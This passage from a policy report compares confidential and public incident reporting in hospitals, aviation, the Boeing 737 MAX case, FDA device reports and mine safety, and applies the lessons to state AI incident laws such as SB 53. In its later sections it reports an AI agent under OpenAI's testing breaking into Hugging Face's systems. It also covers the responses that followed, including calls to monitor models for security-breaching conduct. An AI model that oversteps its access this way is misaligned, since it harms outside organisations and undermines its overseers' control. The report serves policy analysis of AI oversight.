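
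A companion memo, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), is more relevant to AI companies because it concerns what an organisation reports once it knows about an event. It found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events, and that hospitals had reported 5.

| Where the report was due | Events hospitals had to report | Events they reported |
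|---|---|---|
| Federal infection-tracking system | 9 | 4 |
| State reporting system | 8 | 1 |
| Either or both | 15 | 5 |

Two events had to be reported in both places. Of the seven events that hospitals failed to report to a state, two contributed to a patient's death and two caused permanent harm. Hospitals also failed to report five of the nine infections, even though they can lose part of their Medicare payments for not reporting them.

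The investigators thought confusion about the rules was a likely cause. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that it developed more than three days later. Other hospitals could not say whether they had reported an event, and the investigators counted those events as unreported. The numbers are far too small to give a reliable national rate. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* includes a similar result in its list of studies, which is that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that led to a major injury and a hospital stay.

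Confidentiality does not increase reporting by an organisation that misreads the definition of a reportable incident. AI developers will have to decide whether an event "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which is harder to judge than the date an infection began.

### Why Minnesota and Pennsylvania don't settle it

Another approach is to compare a state that publishes reports with one that doesn't. Minnesota publishes a yearly report that names each hospital and its serious events. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report but keeps the reports confidential. Pennsylvania receives hundreds of thousands of reports a year, while Minnesota receives hundreds. At first, this gap looks like strong evidence that confidentiality increases reporting.

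Most of the difference comes from which events each state's law covers. Minnesota's covers a short list of grave events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Pennsylvania's also covers events that harmed nobody, which are much more common. Pennsylvania also has more than twice as many people.

Even with matching definitions, report counts would be hard to compare, because the number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that hospitals report. A hospital that reports 20% of its 100 events files 20 reports, and so does a safer and more honest hospital that reports 80% of its 25 events. In the 2012 study, 10 of the 34 administrators whom the inspector general's staff interviewed said they had this kind of problem with their own data, because an increase in reports could mean either more harm or better reporting.

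A fair test would use one definition to identify events in both states' medical records, then check which ones hospitals had reported to the authorities. The federal samples are too small for this. The 2025 memo found only eight events nationwide that hospitals had to report to a state.

### How NASA handles a pilot's report

The best-known confidential system is in aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics sent 106,087 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A report goes through these steps:

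1. The reporter describes an unsafe event or hazard online or on paper. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and address.
2. NASA's staff stamp the report with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days.
3. If the report concerns a crime or an accident, staff forward it, with the name still on it, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators.
4. If it describes a hazard that someone could fix, analysts may send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to act, such as the FAA or an airport.
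5. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
6. They remove the names of people and companies and anything that identifies the aircraft. They send the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing and delete the identifying details from their own records.
7. After a final check, the de-identified record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

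Only about 7% of reports to NASA reach the online database, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA. In those that do, "ZZZ" often replaces the name of the airport. By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts. One series of reports came from pilots dazzled by the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert. NASA issued an alert, state energy officials heard about the problem, and the mirrors were eventually turned so that they no longer reflected light at random into the sky.

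Reporters give up very little and soon learn that someone has read their report. Reynard, who directed the system when he wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, considered this feedback essential because people would stop reporting if they saw no results. He found that reporters admitted to human error in more than 70% of reports and often described their own mistakes in detail.

The design also has drawbacks. Analysts may not check a report with anyone except the reporter, and once the strip identifying the reporter is gone, they cannot contact the reporter either. The system can show that crews keep misreading a certain instruction, but it cannot establish who was at fault in a particular case. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, also warns against using the number of reports as a statistic, because nobody knows what share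 of events pilots report.

### Why the regulator gave the system away

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but other airlines heard nothing, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. AOPA's account adds that the airline, United, had told the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information".

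In May 1975, the FAA set up a reporting programme that promised not to use reports against the people who sent them and offered to waive penalties in most cases. Pilots did not trust the offer. Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting system, told AOPA that the programme had received no reports after six months and that the pilots' union had said the FAA could not be the one to receive them.

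The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to take over. NASA began accepting reports in April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first quarter of operation, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. According to a presentation by NASA (2016), the FAA still pays for most of the work, but NASA funds the director separately to protect the system's independence.

The increase from no reports to 1,464 suggests that the recipient mattered a great deal, since the FAA had already offered a waiver. But other conditions changed too. NASA removed names before anyone at the FAA saw a report, and Connell said an FAA official had insisted on strong immunity to get people talking.

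### What happened in Denmark

Before Denmark strengthened confidentiality, its aviation regulator collected reports from pilots without any legal protection for them. In 1997 it had to reveal their contents under the country's freedom of information law. Christensen (2007), a director at the regulator, recalled in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that airlines then complained and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

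Danish air traffic controllers also failed to report some cases in which aircraft came too close to each other, because they feared punishment if they were partly to blame, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The regulator, the air traffic service and the professional associations took the problem to a parliamentary committee, and in 2001 Parliament unanimously changed the law.

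The new law made reporting compulsory for pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports. It protected anyone who reported within 72 hours from prosecution and from discipline by their employer, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It also made revealing a reporter's identity an offence. An employer could still retrain a controller or take one off duty for safety reasons, but not as a punishment.

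Reports of flight incidents, most of them from pilots, rose by more than 75%. The Danish Civil Aviation Administration's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) counted 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% of these (roughly 870) concerned air traffic control. The regulator gave no earlier figure for air traffic control reports, but it said that many of the events were of a type people had not reported before.

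The increase lasted, and Christensen put the average at about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007. The reports were also useful. Many described aircraft that had nearly strayed onto a runway in use, so the regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. The regulator found that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. By 2006, recorded cases in private flying had fallen from a peak of 52 to 9.

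### Confidentiality, immunity and independence

Three protections were involved in these results, which people often credit to confidentiality. *Confidentiality* limits who can find out what a report contains or who sent it. *Immunity* limits what an authority can do to the reporter once it knows. *Independence* means the recipient has no power to punish anyone.

Reynard distinguished two forms of immunity. Under *use immunity*, the regulator may not use the report as evidence, although it can still act on what it learns elsewhere. Under *transactional immunity*, the reporter escapes the penalty even if the regulator proves the violation by other means. The FAA's waiver is transactional and applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot files within 10 days and has had no other violation in the previous five years, and the event was not a crime or an accident. Reynard thought that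 a reporting system could succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. The waiver is not everyone's motive, since about 42% of reports to NASA have nothing to do with rule-breaking.

Four episodes help to separate the three protections. One comes from the Netherlands, where prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers after an airliner had to abandon its take-off in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Incident reports from Dutch controllers then fell by half, according to the aviation journalist Moxon.

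| Episode | Confidentiality | Immunity | Recipient | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1976 | Stronger | Waiver before and after | Moved from regulator to NASA | From none in six months to 1,464 in a quarter |
| Denmark, 1997 | Lost | None before or after | Regulator throughout | Half the 1996 level by 1998 |
| Netherlands, after 1998 | No known change | Weakened by a prosecution | No known change | Down by half |
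| Denmark, 2001 | Guaranteed by law | Guaranteed by law | Regulator throughout | Flight reports up by more than 75% |

Denmark's experience in 1997 is the best evidence that confidentiality matters by itself, because reports became public while the risk of punishment stayed roughly the same. The Dutch case points just as strongly to immunity. Denmark's 2001 reform shows that a regulator can receive plenty of reports if the law protects reporters well enough, so independence is not always necessary. But the reform also made reporting compulsory, and nobody can say how much of the 75% came from that duty and how much from each protection.

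These figures are all rough, and most come from officials who wanted the protections. The aviation safety researchers Dekker and Laursen went further, writing that people became far more willing to report in every system that adopted confidentiality. They also described reporting dwindling when court proceedings threatened to expose contributors. But a court case brings both publicity and a risk of punishment, so we cannot tell from this which one people feared.

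The AI laws mostly keep reports confidential without keeping them from the authorities that enforce the law. California separates reporting from enforcement a little, because Cal OES receives the reports and cannot sue a developer, but it may pass them to the attorney general, who can. In Illinois and the EU, reports go directly to an authority that enforces the law. In all three places, a developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to write as little as possible, even if the report stays confidential.

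### From pilots to companies

Confidentiality could matter more to a large AI developer than to a pilot, because much of what a company fears comes from publicity. A pilot who admits a mistake risks losing their licence and livelihood, whereas a developer risks a fine it can easily afford, along with lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment. But a company can also estimate how likely an incident is to become public anyway. If researchers, victims and newspapers have exposed several incidents in the past year, the company may see little value in the state's promise of confidentiality.

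Companies are also much easier to identify than pilots. NASA receives some 2,000 reports a week, which helps keep each pilot anonymous. An AI regulator could not copy NASA's public database so easily, because there are only a few frontier developers.

Reporting by a company has two stages. First an engineer must notice the event and tell a manager, and then the company must decide to tell the authorities. The evidence from pilots and nurses applies mainly to the first stage. Keeping reports from the public will not help much there if engineers fear their own managers or don't recognise what they have seen. The leaders of OpenAI's response in July 2026 did not grasp the significance of the message board that colleagues had seen in May, much as hospital staff saw harm and did not think of it as reportable.

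AI developers have an advantage over hospitals at this stage because their systems can log almost everything a model does, and automated monitors can search the logs without waiting for an engineer to speak up. In the 2025 hospital study, record reviews and monitoring uncovered most of the recorded events. A rule on what developers must monitor might therefore produce more reports than a stronger promise of confidentiality.

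The closest evidence for the second stage is that hospitals reported 5 out of 15 events to the authorities. This suggests that organisations can fail to report events they have recorded, even when the law requires it, but it cannot show whether confidentiality would have helped. The hospital executives said it would, at least for less serious events.

The severity of the event matters most when applying this evidence to AI. Neither NASA's promise of confidentiality nor Denmark's immunity covers accidents. The Institute of Medicine wanted officials to publish their findings on deaths and serious injuries, and to protect only the reports of lesser events. California, New York and Illinois have done nearly the opposite. They keep reports of deaths and injuries confidential indefinitely, and they have no protected channel for most near misses, the kind of event that pilots and controllers became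 willing to report once they had protection.

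## What happens when a regulator knows of a danger and does not say so?

An incident report protects people only if the authority that reads it gets the danger fixed or warns those exposed to it. The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of an authority telling the public only part of what it knew about a danger. In December 2018, FAA staff calculated that the aircraft could crash about fifteen more times if Boeing never repaired a fault in its software. The FAA had already warned pilots about the fault, but it did not publish the calculation, and the aircraft kept flying until a second one crashed.

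The FAA produced this estimate itself, whereas an AI regulator would usually start from a developer's report. But both would then have to decide whether to tell the public.

### From Lion Air to the grounding

The fault lay in MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one broken sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's approval.

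The source for most of the events below is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

- **October 29, 2018.** Lion Air flight 610 crashes into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.
- **November 7.** The FAA issues an emergency directive to airlines that fly the MAX.
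- **November 10.** Boeing describes MCAS to its customers. Most MAX pilots have never heard of it, and newspapers report this within two days.
- **December 3.** FAA staff complete the risk analysis. A review board in the agency's Seattle office considers it eight days later. The aircraft keeps flying while Boeing works on new software, which the FAA expects by July 2019.
- **February 14, 2019.** The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, briefs two leaders of the House committee. The FAA describes the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".
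- **March 10.** Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board.
- **March 11.** China grounds the MAX. The FAA tells other countries that it has no data that would justify action.
- **March 12.** By now Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore have also grounded it, and airlines in Brazil, India, South Africa and elsewhere have stopped flying it. That evening the FAA says it still sees no basis for a grounding.
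- **March 13.** Canada grounds the MAX, and the FAA follows at 3 p.m. Satellite data and a part from the wreckage have linked the two crashes.
- **December 11, 2019.** The House committee releases the risk analysis at a hearing, 373 days after FAA staff completed it.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of the analysis in July 2019, four months after the second crash, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

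### What the FAA told pilots

The November directive was public and described the danger plainly. The FAA warned that one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands, and that the crew might struggle to control the aircraft, which could hit the ground. It listed the warnings pilots might see and told them to follow an existing checklist for a *runaway stabiliser*, a fault in which the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down moves by itself.

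The FAA mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive but removed the reference before issuing it. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, told the committee that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, telling the committee that the listed warnings did not clearly point to MCAS and that the fault looked quite different to pilots from an ordinary runaway stabiliser. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training.

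Boeing's message supplied some of the missing information three days later. By mid-November, pilots could find out what MCAS was and which checklist to use. But neither they nor their passengers knew how much risk the FAA thought would remain if pilots followed its advice.

### How the FAA arrived at fifteen crashes

To estimate how many accidents a known fault will cause, the FAA uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. In simplified form, the calculation for the MAX multiplied three things: how long the fleet would fly, how often a bad sensor would set off MCAS, and how often a crew would then fail to recover. The published accounts give these assumptions:

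- **Fleet.** Airlines would eventually fly 4,800 of the aircraft.
- **Lifetime.** The committee gives 30 years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45.
- **Pilots.** One crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The other 99 would react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).
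- **Deaths.** A crash would kill everyone on board, and five people on the ground for every 100 on board.
- **Remedy.** Pilots would have the November directive, but Boeing would never repair MCAS.

The estimate was 15.4 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. The accounts do not give the rate at which MCAS would misfire, but if one misfire in 100 ends in a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 misfires over that period.

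The table applies these figures to the 132 days between the two crashes. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft in that time, which brought the fleet to 387, so an average of about 310 were in service.

| | 30-year lifetime | 45-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Total flying by 4,800 aircraft | 144,000 aircraft-years | 216,000 aircraft-years |
| Fatal crashes per year, full fleet | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Average time between crashes, full fleet | 23 months | 35 months |
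| Expected misfires between the two crashes | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected crashes between the two crashes | 0.012 | 0.008 |

The FAA projected a fatal crash every two or three years once the full fleet was in service. But fewer than a tenth of the planned aircraft were flying, so its assumptions implied only about a 1% chance of a second crash in those 132 days. These figures are rough because they are calculated as if every aircraft flew for the whole period. If the fleet built up gradually, the risk per aircraft would be somewhat higher.

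The table suggests that the FAA may have judged the sensors well but been far too optimistic about the pilots. Its figures imply about one misfire in that period, and one occurred. One event cannot prove this explanation, and the second crash may have been very bad luck, but other flights also support it. By December 2018, the FAA knew of two flights on which MCAS had misfired, and only one crew had recovered. Neither crew had seen the directive, but the Ethiopian crew also crashed, four months after the FAA issued it.

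Even the FAA's own estimate of the crash rate was far above the usual limit, which Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, gave as "10 to the minus 9", or one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, which is typical for an airliner, the FAA's estimate works out to one crash every 28 to 42 million flight hours, a rate 24 to 36 times the limit.

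### Why the FAA kept the aircraft flying

Dickson defended the decision at the December 2019 hearing, although he had not been at the agency when it was made. According to the U.S. House transcript, he said that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, and that early data also pointed to problems with maintenance and the crew's performance. He argued that the agency had believed its emergency directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported. According to Marco Eagle, he also acknowledged that the analysis showed an "unacceptable level of risk" but said the FAA had begun to act on it.

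His written answers weaken the first point. He told the committee that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS. Investigators needed a year to establish every cause of the crash, but the FAA knew about the most dangerous one within days. The point about the directive is also weak, because the FAA expected the fifteen crashes even with the directive in force.

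The best defence is that the projection covered decades and the FAA expected a repair within months. The projection's assumptions implied about a 2% chance of another crash between December 3 and the start of July, even if Boeing kept delivering aircraft at the same pace. An official who trusted those assumptions could consider that risk tolerable, especially since grounding the fleet would have stranded passengers and cost airlines a lot of money.

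The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the crashes followed the agency's own process for assessing risk, according to HSToday. But the FAA's guidance was about ten years old, and the agency lacked measurable data on how people behave in such emergencies, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The FAA therefore had little basis for assuming that 99 crews in 100 would recover.

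Two accounts of the same review differ on how the FAA responded to the second crash. Flying, an aviation magazine, wrote that FAA engineers had urged an immediate grounding and that senior officials overruled them. AVweb wrote that officials had waited for better data and had not overridden an internal recommendation. In both accounts, the FAA waited while other countries acted.

### Would publishing the number have grounded the aircraft?

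DeFazio asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX as soon as it had the analysis. Even if the agency had published the figure, public pressure might not have forced a grounding. In November 2018, newspapers in several countries reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, and American Airlines' pilots confronted the company over it, but no major regulator grounded the aircraft. The FAA could also have presented the figure alongside the expected July repair and the low risk until then.

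Other governments grounded the MAX in March with less analysis than the FAA had, but they had just seen a second new aircraft crash in similar circumstances, so their decisions do not show what they would have done in December. A forecast of fifteen crashes is much easier to understand than an explanation of flight software. Some of the 59 airlines flying the MAX by March might have grounded their own aircraft if they had seen the forecast.

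The stronger argument for publication is that outsiders could have challenged the assumption about pilots. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. Airlines and pilots' unions had simulators and experienced crews, and could have run similar tests if they had known how much depended on the way pilots responded.

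A more realistic estimate of how often crews would fail to recover might have changed the decision. The FAA's assumptions imply about two misfires between December and July. A crash before the repair was unlikely if one crew in 100 failed to recover, but if half failed, as in the two cases known at the time, the FAA should have expected about one crash.

Publishing the calculation in December would have given pilots and engineers 97 days before the Ethiopian crash to find its weakest part, though it would probably not have grounded the whole fleet at once. They might also have won better training. In January, Boeing was still proposing that pilots only have to read about MCAS.

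### The FDA's unpublished device reports

For about twenty years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, let some manufacturers report problems in a way that the public could not see. These reports contained much more information than a single alarming forecast.

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that could do so. The agency normally puts each report in a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of trouble. In the late 1990s, the agency began a programme called *alternative summary reporting*. Companies with an exemption could report many well-known problems together in a periodic spreadsheet, though they still had to report deaths individually. The FDA wanted to save its staff from reading thousands of near-identical reports,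 but it did not put the spreadsheets in MAUDE.

*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Jewett, 2019), a Kaiser Health News investigation, found that companies had sent at least 1.1 million reports this way since 2016. The reports covered about 100 types of device, including the surgical stapler, which surgeons use to close tissue and blood vessels inside the body. If a stapler misfires, the patient can bleed heavily or develop a severe infection.

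In 2016, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into a hidden database. A surgeon who searched MAUDE would have found fewer than 1% of that year's reports and might reasonably have thought that staplers rarely failed.

The FDA published two counts of stapler reports in 2019. The first covered individual reports, and the second also included the summaries.

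| FDA count | Period | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | January 2011 to March 2018 | 366 | Over 9,000 | Over 32,000 | Over 41,000 |
| May 2019 | 2011 to 2018 | 412 | 11,181 | 98,404 | 109,997 |

The second count covers nine more months, which explains some of the increase. But malfunctions roughly tripled, while deaths rose by only 13%. So most of the incidents the public had not known about were malfunctions, many of them near misses that could have warned surgeons before a patient was hurt.

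The day after Jewett's story, the FDA wrote to doctors and hospitals about the risks of staplers. It then proposed moving them out of its lowest-risk category, and completed the change in 2021. The story probably sped this up but may not have been the only cause. The FDA's first count stopped in March 2018, which suggests staff were already studying the problem. In June 2019 the agency ended the programme and released about 5.7 million old reports.

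FDA staff had the spreadsheets and could have published a warning at any time. The summary format probably made their work easier, but it also kept outsiders from noticing any pattern the staff had missed. A yearly total under the state AI laws could hide patterns in the same way.

### Why regulators stay silent

Both agencies seem to have stayed silent for ordinary reasons, not because they set out to conceal a danger they thought urgent. Most of those reasons could also apply to an AI regulator.

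Regulators often depend on the companies they regulate for facts. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports an inspector general's finding that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. They began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019, a month after they had calculated the risk. An agency in this position may hesitate to contradict the company in public because it cannot be sure of its own view. Cal OES would know even less, because it cannot demand more than the few sentences a developer first submits.

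Officials may also worry about alarming people, though the evidence for this is thinner. The FAA said it removed the name MCAS to avoid confusing pilots, which is different from fearing public panic. At the 2019 hearing, Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, worried about the effect of questioning the safety system and said "I want people to feel safe getting in the air". He was speaking for himself, a year after the analysis, but a regulator responsible for public confidence in an industry could easily feel the same pressure. SB 53 allows officials to withhold information that would endanger the public, and an official could confuse that danger with the harm bad news would do to the industry or the agency.

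When a repair is under way, a regulator's silence about the danger seems temporary. Bahrami confirmed to the committee's staff that the FAA had decided the changes to MCAS could wait while the aircraft flew. In November 2018, a Boeing official told pilots that the repair might take about six weeks. The FAA later expected it by July 2019, but did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020. Each new date could seem close enough to justify waiting. AI developers can often change a model or its safeguards within days, so the argument for waiting will sometimes be stronger. But an authority that can't test the repair would have to take the developer's word that it worked.

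Nobody outside the agency could object. The risk analysis went to a board in Seattle, and Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said he was not familiar with its details. The FAA refused to tell the House committee which of its leaders had known about the analysis. A separate Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that the Transportation Department's lawyers had failed to produce documents the committee's chairman had requested, and that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review. According to Jewett, even a recent FDA commissioner had been unaware of that agency's summary reporting programme.

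Congress could eventually investigate the FAA because two widely known crashes had killed 346 people. If an AI regulator misjudged a confidential report of a near miss, legislators might not know there was anything to investigate. Cal OES does not have to explain in its yearly summary what it did about any incident.

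## What does publication achieve that a filed report does not?

A confidential report reaches only the officials listed in a statute, while a published one also reaches voters, investors, victims, rival developers and officials elsewhere, who can act without waiting for the regulator. Political scientists have a theory of when such news leads to new policy. Other researchers have measured how companies behave once the public learns what a regulator already knew.

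### How an event gets onto the political agenda

Legislators have time for only a few of the problems people bring to them. John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy, described policymaking as three streams that run mostly separately. The *problem stream* contains the conditions people want the government to fix, the *policy stream* proposals specialists have already worked out, and the *politics stream* includes party control, interest groups and the national mood. A *policy window* opens when someone can attach a ready proposal to a problem while the politics are favourable, and it usually closes quickly.

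The political scientist Kingdon thought that problems often need "a little push" before officials notice them. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term *focusing event* to his 1984 book, where it covered disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, narrowed the definition so that researchers could measure such events. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible harm. The harm affects or threatens a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

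The Hugging Face break-in met this definition once OpenAI announced its role on July 21, 2026. It was sudden and unprecedented, it harmed one company and suggested that others could be next, and most legislators presumably learned of it from the news, as the public did. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report, and Hugging Face had also kept quiet, the break-in would have been just as sudden and harmful, but a few officials would have known about it and the public would not. It would therefore not have met the definition's last condition.

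The timing of disclosure affects who shapes the debate. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, distinguishes the specialists who work on many issues in parallel from the wider political system, which takes up issues one at a time. A focusing event can move an issue from the specialists to the wider system. People who prefer existing policy may try to contain the issue, or slow the discussion until the alarm fades and attention turns to what a solution would cost. A confidential system gives the developer and the agency this extra time automatically. By the time anyone else hears of the incident, they may be able to present it as a problem they have already solved.

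A confidential report can still become a focusing event if it leaks. If only Cal OES staff had read it before then, legislators and the public would learn its contents at the same time, and the secrecy might make them angrier. But that could happen months late, or never.

The yearly summaries in California, New York and Illinois are closer to what Kingdon called *indicators*, statistics such as the unemployment rate that can show a problem getting worse. DeLeo and colleagues write that indicators often fail to attract attention without a further push. They can succeed if they rise fast enough, as case counts did during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. A figure published once a year can hardly build that kind of pressure.

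### Most events change little

Birkland calls these events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention they will attract. In his research, he looked for effects over the two years after an event, which for the OpenAI announcement would mean waiting until July 2028. He also stresses that an event may change nothing. It can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but only if there is a suitable proposal and the politics are favourable.

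The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 had both. According to DeLeo and colleagues, it ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also get enormous attention but rarely lead to new policy, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own explanations and remedies. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that such opportunities tend to arise as experience of a problem accumulates. Even when legislators do pass a law, it may only increase funding for existing programmes.

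An issue can also reach the agenda without being discovered suddenly and by everyone at once. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the news media, although it did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it built up over weeks and experts had expected something like it. But the public could watch the number of cases rise, whereas nobody outside the agency can watch confidential incident reports accumulate.

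### When the regulator already had the facts

Publicity can also change what companies do under existing law. This is hard to test because most disclosure rules give new information to the regulator and the public at the same time. A US rule on mine safety is an exception.

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, Congress required mining companies that file reports with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in those reports. The companies also had to tell investors within four business days if an inspector ordered miners out because of an imminent danger. The mine safety regulator had already published these records on its website, so the rule only put them where investors were more likely to look.

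In *The Real Effects of Mandated Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and two other accounting researchers compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not, before and after the rule took effect. Both groups had to follow the same safety laws, and the regulator published both groups' records online. At the mines covered by the new rule, citations for safety violations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to the other mines. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings suggested that investors had become more aware of safety problems.

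The fall in citations is especially persuasive because inspectors issue them, so a company cannot lower the number by reporting less. Labour productivity also fell at these mines, which suggests that their owners put real effort into safety. The main reason for doubt is that the regulator stepped up enforcement after the explosion. If it concentrated on mines owned by large listed companies, enforcement may explain part of the improvement.

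Publicity about one company can also change how other companies behave. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared what happened around workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. OSHA knew about the violations either way, but nearby employers probably would not have heard of most fines without the publicity.

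The best-known American disclosure programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, gives more mixed evidence. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. When the first figures came out in 1989, the companies named in them lost an average of $4.1 million in market value in a day, according to James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995). Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry. Total reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade.

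But the factories supply these figures themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) checked them against government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match what the monitors measured. Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts may have come from factories that dropped below the threshold for reporting a chemical and no longer had to report it, even if they still released some. The programme also gave regulators much information they had not had before, so its results cannot show what publication achieved by itself.

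AI incident reports are more like the toxics figures than the mining citations, because the developer decides whether an event meets the legal definition. If California published the reports, a falling count could mean fewer incidents or less reporting, as with hospitals. Publication would therefore work better if someone independent, such as an auditor with access to the developer's logs, could check for unreported incidents.

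### What followed OpenAI's statement

The July announcement offers a rough test of these ideas on an AI company. Officials, competitors and OpenAI itself all responded within weeks.

- **July 24 to 27.** Technology companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta urge the US government not to ban *open-weight models*, which anyone can download. Dozens of companies then form an alliance to build open-source security tools, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.
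- **By August 3.** Fifteen Republican state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records, as reported by Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.
- **August.** OpenAI says it has paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, until it has stronger security controls.
- **August 21.** OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53.
- **August 24.** Alabama's attorney general subpoenas the company.
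- **September.** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opens an investigation, and the governor orders a review of the state's AI safety laws.
- **September 30.** Bonta's office serves a subpoena. OpenAI says it has sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.
- **November 16.** California sues OpenAI.

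OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Now it wanted the act to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no other major AI laboratory had yet called for changes to the act.

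OpenAI said that securing its tests had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* reports a two-week halt, but an AI system wrote that summary, so the figure needs better support.

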